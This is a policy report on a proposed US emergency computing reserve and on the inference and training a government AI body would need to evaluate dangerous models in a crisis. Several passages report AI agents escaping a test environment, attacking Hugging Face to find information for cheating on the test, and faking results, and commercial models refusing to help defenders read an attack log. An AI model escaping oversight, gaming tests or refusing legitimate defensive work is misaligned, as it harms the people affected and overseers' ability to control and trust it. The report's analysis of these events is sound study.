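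The National Science and Technology Council summarised all seven responses in its blueprint for the reserve. One came from the Consortium's executive committee and three from organisations that had helped found the Consortium: Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lawrence Livermore and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The others came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the company Immortal Machines and the disease modeller Jacob Barhak. Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not respond, and neither did any health agency. The council therefore learned little about whether anyone outside the Consortium wanted a reserve or would lend computing capacity to one.

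Hewlett Packard Enterprise wanted the strictest rule for lenders, which would bar them from opting out when their machines matched a need. That position is easier for a company that sells supercomputers than for a laboratory that would have to interrupt its own work. The company also warned that an emergency might disable some of the computers. Immortal Machines wanted the reserve to support commercially secret research where necessary, and Barhak wanted no restrictions on who could apply.

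### What the blueprint proposed

The council imagined a coalition of computer owners and technical experts who would be on call for emergencies, much as the Consortium's members had been, but with permanent staff and rules agreed beforehand.

A programme office would run the reserve. Between emergencies, its staff would recruit members, keep the application system ready and work out how to share data securely. During an emergency, they would handle proposals, match them with machines and track the results. Afterwards, they would manage the return to normal.

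The office would also write the conditions for starting and stopping the reserve in each kind of crisis it could foresee. A separate federal body would approve each activation and the rules for sharing computing time, and would check that the office obeyed privacy and security law. The Consortium did not separate these roles. If a crisis matched none of the prepared conditions, the office could still ask the federal body to act. An advisory board of users and computer owners would periodically review the whole arrangement.

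The council put off choosing the triggers. This was a large omission because the triggers determine how often owners have to give up their machines, and few would sign an agreement without knowing that.

Members would sign agreements in advance on how much computing they would provide, how quickly they would provide it, and whether the government would reimburse them. Other agreements would cover cooperation between federal agencies. The council also wanted a simple intellectual property framework, so that companies could use the reserve without publishing everything.

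The office would hold an exercise at least once a year. The council meant the exercises to test the software and the links between machines, and to introduce supercomputer staff to the epidemiologists, hurricane modellers and crisis managers who would need their help.

The council wanted the reserve to support sensitive work, including defence, as well as open research. But it expected users to come from the broad scientific community, and each proposal would include a plan to release the project's data and code to the public. A government AI body testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon could hardly promise that. The council didn't write the second set of rules that sensitive work would have needed.

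The plan didn't consider an AI emergency, which was not unusual in 2021. Its examples were hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfires, pandemics, chemical spills and space missions in trouble.

### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The Consortium's leaders, writing in Scientific American, compared a permanent computing reserve to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's underground store of crude oil. The computing reserve's pilot office cites the Strategic National Stockpile, which holds medical supplies. Neither is a close match, because a supercomputer's idle hours can't be saved for later.

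The council chose better models in the merchant marine and the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, civilian ships and aircraft that do ordinary work until the military needs them. The air fleet dates from the early 1950s, after the Berlin airlift. American airlines contract to provide particular aircraft, with crews, to the Defense Department in an emergency. The airlines still operate and maintain the aircraft, while the military decides where they fly and pays for the flights.

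In return, the airlines can compete to carry troops and cargo for the government in peacetime. Airlines that commit more aircraft are entitled to more of this business, so membership can pay for itself even if no emergency occurs.

The fleet has three activation stages, which correspond roughly to a regional crisis, a major war and a national mobilisation. The head of the military's Transportation Command activates a stage with the defense secretary's approval, and the airlines then have a day or two to get their aircraft ready.

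The Defense Department has activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet three times: for the Gulf War of 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. The last activation came on 22 August 2021, a week after Kabul fell, and called up 18 aircraft from six airlines. They carried evacuees only on onward flights from bases in the Gulf and Europe, which freed military transports for the more dangerous flights into and out of Kabul. The contracts already existed, so nobody had to negotiate terms that week. It was a small test, though, because the fleet had several hundred aircraft and the activation put little strain on the airlines.

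A reserve of computers would differ from the air fleet in several ways. A passenger jet can carry evacuees as readily as tourists, but software often needs work before it will run on an unfamiliar machine. Airlines also had spare aircraft in 2021 because the pandemic had cut demand for long flights, whereas supercomputers usually have few idle nodes. But computers do not have to be moved to the site of a crisis, and users can prepare their software on them years ahead.

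The difference in rewards probably matters most. Airlines want the government's business, but national laboratories and many university centres run on government money, so the promise of government contracts means little to them. For them, the council suggested paying for extra machines. Commercial cloud firms are more like airlines, because federal agencies are valuable customers. The council suggested exploring ways to reimburse these firms for the computing they supplied. It did not propose the nearest equivalent to the airlines' bargain, which would have been to give federal cloud contracts only to firms that had promised emergency capacity.

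### What it would have cost

The council estimated that the programme office would cost $2 million a year, and that a shared software platform, through which users could apply for time and run their programs on any member's machine, would cost another $2 million a year. Together they would have taken only about 0.05 per cent of the $7.8 billion that the White House requested for federal research in computing and networking in 2026.

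The machines were the most expensive part of the plan. The council wanted each participating agency to increase its annual spending on computing resources by 20 per cent. It based the figure on "experiences with similar models at agencies", but did not name the agencies or show a calculation.

The owner would have used the whole enlarged computer, including the extra machines, for ordinary work, and in return would have had to hand over much more than 20 per cent of it in an emergency. Frontera, the Texas supercomputer that contributed the most in 2020, shows how this might have worked. It had 8,008 main nodes, and the equivalent of about 2,400 went to COVID-19 research for six months. With 20 per cent more capacity, it would have had about 1,600 extra nodes, so its ordinary users would have lost about 800, a tenth of the original machine instead of nearly a third.

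The National Science Foundation is spending an initial $457 million to build its next large computing facility at the same Texas centre, according to UT Austin's *Texas Advanced Computing Center to Lead Groundbreaking NSF Computing Facility* (2024). The 20 per cent would have been about $91 million of that, enough to pay for the office and the platform for nearly 23 years. This estimate is high because building a facility involves more than buying computers. But it covers only one facility at one agency, and the Department of Energy owns much larger machines.

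The $4 million would have made a fast response possible without the luck and overwork that the Consortium relied on in 2020. The 20 per cent would mostly have protected other scientists from delays. A government short of money could have started with the office and the agreements, accepted the delays, and added machines later.

### One exercise and one workshop

The Consortium stopped taking requests on 1 May 2022, with no successor ready. It had run down gradually as fewer people applied.

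That July, Manish Parashar of the National Science Foundation, who had helped write the blueprint, gave federal computing officials a list of next steps. *National Strategic Computing Reserve (NSCR)* (Parashar, 2022) called for tabletop exercises (structured discussions of an imaginary crisis), workshops on wildfires, hurricanes, floods and nuclear disasters, and closer study of triggers, incentives and data sharing. The council had recommended much the same in October 2021.

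By 2024 the reserve had a pilot programme office within the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates federal research on computing. NITRD describes the office as "an initiative to envision a pathway for rapid access" to computing, which falls far short of running a reserve. The office's members are the Defense Department, the Army, the Energy Department's Office of Science, the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and NITRD's own coordinators. Including the National Institutes of Health corrects one of the Consortium's mistakes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency is not a member, nor is the Commerce Department, which contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

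On 21 August 2024 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, held a tabletop exercise for NITRD. *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), a summary from the institute's parent organisation, IDA, calls it the reserve's first exercise. The council had wanted at least one a year.

*National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes an exercise in which twenty experts, mostly from agencies with large computers, discussed two hypothetical disasters: a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State. The participants wrote ideas on flip charts and worksheets, and tested no machines or software. The organisers did not invite private companies, which they meant to consult later. Before the exercise, they sent out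 a questionnaire about each agency's resources and legal powers, but received only six responses.

The participants could not say what the reserve was for. Nobody thought it should respond to all of the more than a dozen emergencies FEMA was dealing with at the time, but they wanted it to act more often than once a pandemic. They had not settled whether it should support research, such as predicting how an eruption would affect the world's atmosphere, or operations, such as planning evacuation routes. Several said that settling the scope should come first. More than three years after the council published its plan, Cohen and Patel's report described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity".

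The choice between research and operations is especially important for an AI crisis, because officials who must decide within days whether to restrict an AI model need a reserve built for operations. A reserve built for research suits longer work, such as a scientist's two-year project.

The participants named legal authority as the main obstacle. An agency needs it to spend money and staff time on another agency's problem. Cohen and Patel report that even in a crisis, getting it can take months and may require Congress or the president to act. Some participants expected the paperwork between agencies to be harder than making their computers and databases work together. Participants disagreed on whether agencies should sign agreements with each other or directly with the reserve. Some agencies must publish their data while others must keep theirs private, and each group expected trouble sharing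 with the other.

In March 2020, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and NASA could offer their machines within days and without a new law because they already lent computers to outside scientists as part of their work. An agency that doesn't normally share its computers, or one that wants to borrow them for something other than science, may lack the legal authority to do so. CAISSI would be borrowing for something other than science, so it has more reason than the biologists did to want the legal work done early.

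The participants did agree about how the reserve should stop. They wanted every project to know from the start that its computing time was limited, and some suggested arranging ordinary grants for work that needed to continue. They also pointed out that the end of a crisis may be unclear. It was unclear for COVID-19, and it could easily be unclear for a crisis involving a dangerous AI model that people had already copied.

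The last activity on NITRD's list is a workshop called DECIDE, which NITRD, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation hosted on 4 and 5 March 2025. The SCI Institute, a computing centre at the University of Utah, presents the workshop partly as a way to provide resources for the reserve. The workshop's report, *Enhancing national security and resilience through computational decision support* (2025), covers methods for making high-stakes decisions under uncertainty. Those methods would help the reserve's eventual users, but the report doesn't settle who would lend them computers.

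The reserve then seems to have disappeared from public view. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual account of federal computing research, does not mention it in the pages on large computing systems. The pilot office may still exist, but it shows little sign of activity.

Nobody has published an explanation. Lack of money can't fully explain why there was no proper office, since $2 million a year is a small sum. It better explains the missing machines, particularly since budgets were tightening. The same supplement records a proposal to cut computing research at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather agency, from $96.7 million in 2025 to $47.6 million in 2026. An agency facing such a cut is unlikely to agree to pay a 20 per cent surcharge. The reserve also never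 became any agency's main job, and by 2022 the shared urgency that had sustained the Consortium was gone.

### What took up parts of the idea

Three other programmes do some of what the council wanted. Only one is meant for emergencies, and it has the least computing power.

The New York Academy of Sciences, a private scientific society, started the International Science Reserve with IBM and other partners at about the time the Consortium closed. The Reserve recruits scientists from many countries before a crisis, runs practice exercises, including one on wildfires, and aims to connect its members with its partners' computing, data and expertise when they need them. It therefore took over the Consortium's emergency function and its international membership. But it owns no supercomputers and has no official powers, so in a crisis it would depend on goodwill, as the Consortium did. It has not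 yet handled an emergency on the scale of COVID-19.

The **National AI Research Resource** is a federal scheme that gives researchers, teachers and students access to computers, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024. The pilot served about 900 teams in its first two and a half years, and NSF counts more than 25 private partners. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs it with the Texas centre that operated Frontera.

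The operations centre will do much of what the council planned for the reserve's office and platform. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the centre's staff will coordinate computer owners in government, universities and industry, build a single national website for applications, and train and support users. The centre will cost $7 million a year, more than the $4 million the council wanted for the office and platform together. The government was evidently willing to pay for this kind of coordination when it was for everyday research.

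The centre's listed tasks do not include emergency response, and Bruch mentions no triggers, exercises or way to move urgent work ahead of other users. The resource is meant to make AI more secure and trustworthy, so academics can use it in ordinary times to study the risks of AI. Adding an emergency function would be fairly cheap, because the centre will already have the staff, the website and regular contact with the owners. The centre would still need the owners' agreement to interrupt other work, and probably separate rules for secret research.

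The resource's own legal footing is insecure. In March 2025 members of Congress reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish it in law. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) noted that the bill authorised no specific funding. If Congress didn't provide any, the National Science Foundation would have to take the money from its other programmes, and the association doubted that private donations could make up the difference. Nobody seems to have introduced a bill for the computing reserve, which would have had fewer everyday users to lobby for it.

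President Trump set up the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme, in November 2025 to speed up science by combining AI with the department's supercomputers. It is much larger than anything the council proposed. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the government had committed more than $5 billion and chosen the first 278 projects. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported another $159 million in awards that October.

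In May 2026 the department created a Genesis Mission Consortium, which by July had more than 340 members, about eight times as many as the COVID-19 Consortium. They included 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. Microsoft promised $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years, plus $20 million for engineering and support. The partners are similar to those of 2020, and some are the same organisations, but they have now joined a long-term research programme.

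The mission has no announced emergency function. The closest is a research challenge to detect biological threats early and trace their source. In a crisis, the department could still reassign time on its own machines, as it did in 2020, and the new consortium gives it current contacts at most of the organisations it would want to ask for help. But Burt mentions no promise by members to lend their computers.

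Some of the people who built the COVID-19 Consortium are now in a position to arrange such agreements. Michael Kratsios, who took Dario Gil's phone call on 17 March 2020, now directs the White House science office and announced the Genesis Mission's $5 billion. Gil left IBM to become the Energy Department's under secretary for science, the post Paul Dabbar held in 2020. Gil won Senate confirmation in September 2025 and became director of the Genesis Mission when it began. In 2025 Dabbar became deputy secretary of commerce, the second most senior official in the department that contains CAISSI.

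## What would a government AI body need extra computing for in a crisis?

A government AI body would mainly need extra computing for inference, or running a trained AI model to get output. Its staff would run the model under investigation and use other models to read logs or look for software flaws. They would do much less training, which changes the model itself. The computing for a typical investigation might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but a search for rare abilities, or for flaws in many programs, could cost $10 million or more. In the best-documented incident of 2026, responders had more trouble getting usable models and information than getting machines.

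### CAISSI

CAISSI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, ABC News reported. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, paying 40 people would use the whole budget and leave nothing for computing.

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISSI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the figure insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many top technical experts the centre could hire.

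CAISSI has no permanent director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, now also serves as acting director.

It is also unclear who is in charge of CAISSI's staff. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a Reuters article citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the two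 men to help manage the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that they feared political pressure on the centre's findings, while others hoped for more prominence and money. The centre has stopped publishing its test results, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the critics are right. Congress began asking in August why publication had stopped. The move could help if CAISSI ever has to borrow computers, because Kratsios helped to assemble the Consortium in 2020 and could reach the owners of large machines much faster than the acting head of a small centre.

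### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives the leading role in testing models for cyber abilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests that several agencies develop together. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only consulted.

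Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any licence or compulsory approval. CBS News (2026) reported that officials finalised the details of the voluntary scheme in August, but that the White House had not published them a month later.

The order came with no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report also finds it unclear which agencies should do technical jobs such as building the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. It proposes federally funded research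 centres as independent assessors because they already have technical staff and secure buildings. One of the centres it suggests is part of IDA, whose policy institute ran the computing reserve's only exercise in 2024.

The testing scheme covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that helped somebody make a chemical weapon, or one that escaped from a test without unusual hacking skills. CAISSI seems the natural body to handle those cases, but nobody appears to have decided who will. In October 2026 Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The owner of a supercomputer could therefore get requests from several parts of the government during one crisis, whereas in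 2020 most requests came from a single White House office.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most powerful AI models before their developers release them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In October 2026 the government promised it £120 million ($161 million) on top of its £66 million a year. The new money is 16 times what CAISSI gets annually, though the British institute may have to spread it over several years.

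HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the software behind essential services, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in prepaid credits for their models, three times the institute's annual budget. Britain has already arranged for AI developers to supply a large amount of inference for security work, although for a long research programme and not for emergencies.

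### A released model with a dangerous ability

By July 2026 the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service mentions the case but describes no tests behind the decision, so its account is little help in estimating how much computing such a decision takes.

Officials facing that choice would want to know how reliably the model can do the dangerous thing, whether its safeguards prevent it, and whether other models can do it too. To find out, they would run evaluations, which are structured tests that use inference to measure what a model can do or tends to do.

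A model can respond differently each time it gets the same task, so testers have to repeat their tests. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts. If the attempts are independent, ten of them have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the ability. A hundred attempts raise the chance to 63 per cent, and 300 raise it to 95 per cent. A criminal who can make thousands of attempts would find a 1 per cent success rate very useful, so the testers need enough computing to run hundreds.

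Testers also have to look for abilities that a model does not normally display. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a low score may only show that the model refused. The developer can supply a version with fewer safeguards, or testers can train the model a little further on similar tasks and retest it. To do this training, they need either the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a service from the developer that does it for them. Anyone who obtained the weights could do the same training, so the score after it is a better guide to the danger if the weights leak.

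FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes an evaluation about as large as one a government body might run. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which got about half the questions right on average, while the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. This suggests that testers can't assume a model's safeguards will work just because it recognises the risk.

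After restricting a model, officials would also want to know how long the restriction would help. The AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, officials who suspend access to a closed model would have about half a year before criminals could download a similar one. A government AI body would have to keep testing open-weight models during that time, and it could not recall any that turned out to be dangerous.

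### Agents outside their makers' control

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), they were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. The breach was serious but did limited damage.

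To work out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face's staff gave an AI model the attack log of more than 17,000 events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The model helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours, whereas such work usually takes days.

Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models, which refused to help because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face had lacked a suitable model, but as an AI company it had the hardware and expertise to switch to one. A hospital or a small government office might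 have had neither.

Hugging Face also lacked information. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone. Booth notes that the reporting laws in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee also told Booth that the company did not monitor models by default while evaluating them. More computing would not have helped a government body that had not heard about the incident.

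The investigation that followed used much more computing. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done and why. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a copy of METR's summary. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unedited transcripts of the agents' work. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI also let them put far more text through its models than customers usually can, so that they could analyse the transcripts quickly. METR (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 of free credits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

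A government AI body would have the same tasks. It would use inference to search logs and transcripts, and to put a copy of the agent back into similar situations many times to see how often it misbehaves. If other copies were still running, the body might also use AI models to watch them around the clock. Finding the cause is harder, and might require searching the model's training data and perhaps training altered versions to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse the training data after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

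METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) recounts incidents that other companies have disclosed since July. Most of these incidents probably need no emergency computing. If a reserve activated for every one, its lenders would soon lose patience, so somebody would have to decide in advance how serious an incident must be to activate it.

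### A wave of software flaws

AI models can find security flaws in software much faster than people can. If a new model found thousands in widely used programs, defenders would have to fix them before attackers found the same ones. The US and British governments are both preparing for this. Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and help distribute repairs. The Treasury did not specifically ask Congress for money for the clearinghouse in 2027. Britain's new £70 million centre has a similar purpose.

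The computing falls into several steps:

- **Searching.** AI models read the code of many programs and report possible flaws. This is inference, and the amount grows with the number and size of the programs.
- **Checking.** Some reports will be wrong, and several teams may report the same flaw. AI models can sort the reports, but somebody must also run the software to see whether each flaw is real. Ordinary processors can do most of that.
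- **Repairing.** A model proposes a change to the code, and ordinary processors run the program's tests to see whether the change breaks anything else. A model may need several tries.
- **Installing.** The people who run each system have to update it. This takes little computing but a great deal of work.

Existing models can do most of this without further training, although a government might want to train one specially for unusual software, such as the programs that control power stations.

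The last step, installing the repairs, is likely to be the slowest. The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that need help. Such organisations have few technical staff, and many can't switch off a system in the middle of the day to install a repair. Borrowed computers might even make things worse if they confirmed flaws faster than people could install the repairs, because a list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to anyone who steals it. COVID-19 researchers had a milder version of this problem in 2020, when they used computers to identify possible drugs faster than laboratories and trials could test them.

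### What would it cost?

AI companies normally charge for inference by the token, a unit of text that is usually shorter than a word. The cost of an evaluation is the number of tasks, times the attempts per task, times the tokens per attempt, times the price per token. For example, 200 tasks with ten attempts each make 2,000 attempts. If each attempt uses 10 million tokens, the evaluation uses 20 billion, which cost $200,000 at $10 per million.

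The table applies the same formula to other jobs. The 600 questions and 30 models in the first row come from DualChem. The other quantities are assumptions, including the price, which varies greatly between models.

| Job | Tasks | Attempts at each | Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualChem's 600 questions, put to 30 models | 18,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 900 million | $9,000 |
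| Long agent tasks, one model | 200 | 10 | 10 million | 20 billion | $200,000 |
| Search for rare abilities, one model | 200 | 100 | 100 million | 2 trillion | $20 million |
| Search for flaws in 1,000 programs | 1,000 | 10 | 100 million | 1 trillion | $10 million |

The computing a test needs depends most on the length of each attempt. A model can answer a chemistry question in a few thousand tokens, but an agent that works for hours uses millions, partly because it keeps rereading its earlier work. Question-and-answer tests therefore need so little computing that no government has to borrow a computer to run them. Agent tests need much more, and the tokens per attempt will rise as agents become able to work for longer.

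The best published check on these estimates is METR's investigation, which used about $400,000 in free credits. At the price in the table, that would buy 40 billion tokens, twice as many as the test with 200 agent tasks would use. The credits were also probably worth more than the pay of the three people who worked at OpenAI, since only five weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and their report. But this is one investigation of one incident, and METR might have used less if it had had to pay for the credits.

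CAISSI could probably afford one such investigation, which would take 4 per cent of its annual budget, but not the $20 million search for rare abilities, which would cost twice its whole budget. The British institute could afford that search, but it would take nearly a quarter of its regular annual budget.

**Speed.** A customer who can afford 20 billion tokens may not be able to get them quickly. To use them in three days, a body would have to process about 77,000 tokens a second. The $20 million search would need 7.7 million a second. AI companies limit how fast each customer can use their models, which is why OpenAI had to raise the limits for the July investigators. In a crisis, surge compute could just be a higher limit, which the developer could grant in minutes.

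**Further training.** As a rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it on one. Training on 100 million tokens would therefore take as much as running the model on 300 million, or 1.5 per cent of the 20 billion tokens in the agent test. Memory is a bigger problem. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, or weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). At two bytes each, they fill about 1.5 terabytes, more than any single GPU can hold. Ordinary training methods need up to eight times as much memory, or about 12 terabytes, although testers can reduce this by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The work therefore needs many GPUs with fast links between them, even if only for a few hours.

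**Finding the cause.** Investigators might look for the cause in a large model's training data, which may be 10 trillion tokens or more. Having an AI model read 10 trillion tokens at $10 per million would cost $100 million, so investigators would have to search a sample or use a much cheaper model. Retraining a large model from scratch to test a theory about its behaviour would take weeks or months and cost far more than any other task here. No plausible emergency pool could supply that much computing, and only the developer would have the necessary data and software.

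### Is computing the real shortage?

For most closed models, officials need access more than computing. These models run on machines that their developers own or rent, and a developer that cooperates can let officials test the model there, so they hardly need other computers. Borrowed computers wouldn't help if the developer refused, because officials would have no model to run on them. The American arrangements are voluntary, and the government can't easily ask for a model it hasn't heard of. OpenAI cooperated generously in July, but it decided what to share and when.

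There are still good reasons to test a closed model outside its developer's systems. A developer that runs the tests on its own machines can usually see them. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that a government needs tests that models have never seen, because models learn the answers to widely available ones. An agency may also want to keep secret which weapons or weaknesses it is asking about. The developer's own systems may not be safe to use either, since in July the agents broke into other OpenAI systems before they reached the internet. In all these cases officials would need a copy of the weights and a secure machine that the developer does not control. The executive order allows for access under strict security conditions, but a company might well hesitate to let the weights, its most valuable asset, leave its premises.

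Staff are probably the next shortage. Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, and the partnership's first test, DualChem, appeared 20 months later. Experts had to choose the questions and reviewers with doctorates had to check them, but running the test on 30 models may have cost only a few thousand dollars. A body facing a new danger without a suitable test could not write a good one in three days, however many GPUs it had. Computing can replace some labour, as the log search at Hugging Face showed, but somebody has to know what to look for and notice when the model is wrong. CAISI has also lost staff and two directors this year.

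Security clearances could cause further delay. The NSA's tests are secret, so the people who run them need clearances, and so would anyone at a borrowed computing centre who could see the results. A new background check can take months. The simplest remedy is to clear a few staff at each likely centre in advance. The weapons laboratories and the federally funded research centres already employ people with clearances, so they would be good places to start.

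The case for surge compute is strongest when somebody releases the weights of a dangerous model to the public. Officials could then download the model themselves, but there may be no cooperative developer to provide machines, especially if the company is in another country. They would need to run long agent tests, train the model further to find its hidden abilities, and search important software for flaws the model can exploit, all at once and partly in secret. This would require large numbers of GPUs for several weeks, which CAISI's budget would not cover.

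## Which machines could run that work?

Most tests a government AI body would want in a crisis need between a few dozen and several hundred modern GPUs, and several public supercomputers are large enough to supply them. The Consortium's entire 2020 pool equaled about 6,300 of these GPUs. Unreleased models are harder to test on public machines because developers will rarely let the weights leave machines they trust.

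### Converting 600 petaflops

The Consortium's 603 petaflops is its speed on 64-bit numbers, while the advertised speeds of AI data centres are for 16-bit or shorter numbers. Analysts often measure AI computing in units of NVIDIA's H100, a GPU launched in 2022 that does about 0.99 petaflops at 16 bits. Dividing 603 by 0.99 understates the Consortium's capacity tenfold, at about 610 H100s, because its GPUs were also much faster at 16 bits than at 64.

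It is better to start from the number of GPUs. The catalogue that Brase and colleagues kept on the Consortium's website gives 49,800, or roughly 50,000. Many were V100s, the type in Summit. NVIDIA (2019) rates the fastest common version of the V100 at 7.8 trillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers and 125 trillion on its tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying tables of 16-bit numbers. If every GPU in the pool was a V100, the sum is:

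- 50,000 × 125 trillion = 6,250 petaflops at 16 bits
- 6,250 ÷ 0.99 = about 6,300 H100s

NVIDIA's specification sheet lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion calculations a second at 16 bits, with an asterisk because that speed depends on sparsity, a shortcut in which half the numbers in a table are zeros and the chip skips them. Few models are built that way, so the usual speed is half as high, about 990 trillion. Using the larger figure would make the pool seem equivalent to only 3,200 H100s.

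Assuming that every GPU was a V100 makes the estimate too high, because the catalogue also lists older types without tensor cores. Leaving out the machines without GPUs makes it slightly too low. The largest of these was Japan's Fugaku, and the part its operators opened early for the pandemic would add the equivalent of about 360 H100s. The total is at least consistent with the Consortium's own figure of about 600 petaflops. At 64-bit precision, 50,000 V100s come to 390 petaflops, which leaves about 210 for machines that relied on ordinary processors. Fugaku supplied 89 of those and South Korea's Nurion about 26. Summit alone accounts for about 3,500 of the estimated 6,300 H100s.

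The largest AI data centre in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI, a research group that studies data centres through satellite images and building permits, estimates its capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about 230 times the pool. The gap may be even wider, because Epoch AI's data on chip ownership compares chips by their speed at 8 bits, which the V100's tensor cores can't handle. On that measure, the pool equals only about 3,200 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about four-fifths of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size would hardly affect the comparison.

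### How many GPUs would the tests need?

A government AI body could do this work on a machine much smaller than Colossus 2. The test of 200 long agent tasks, for example, would use 20 billion tokens and cost about $200,000. A machine would have to process 77,000 tokens a second to finish it in three days.

Running a model takes about two calculations per token for each weight the model uses, and many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. A model that uses 40 billion weights per token needs about 80 billion calculations for each one. At 77,000 tokens a second, that comes to about 6 petaflops. Six H100 chips could do that at peak speed, but they spend much of their time waiting for data. At a tenth of peak speed, the test would need about 60 chips.

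Rental prices give a higher estimate. Renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). At that rate, $200,000 pays for 61,000 hours, or about 850 H100s for three days. The true number is probably lower, since a developer's price per token also has to cover staff, profit and training the model. But the largest closed models may use far more than 40 billion weights per token, so the estimate of 60 could be much too low for them.

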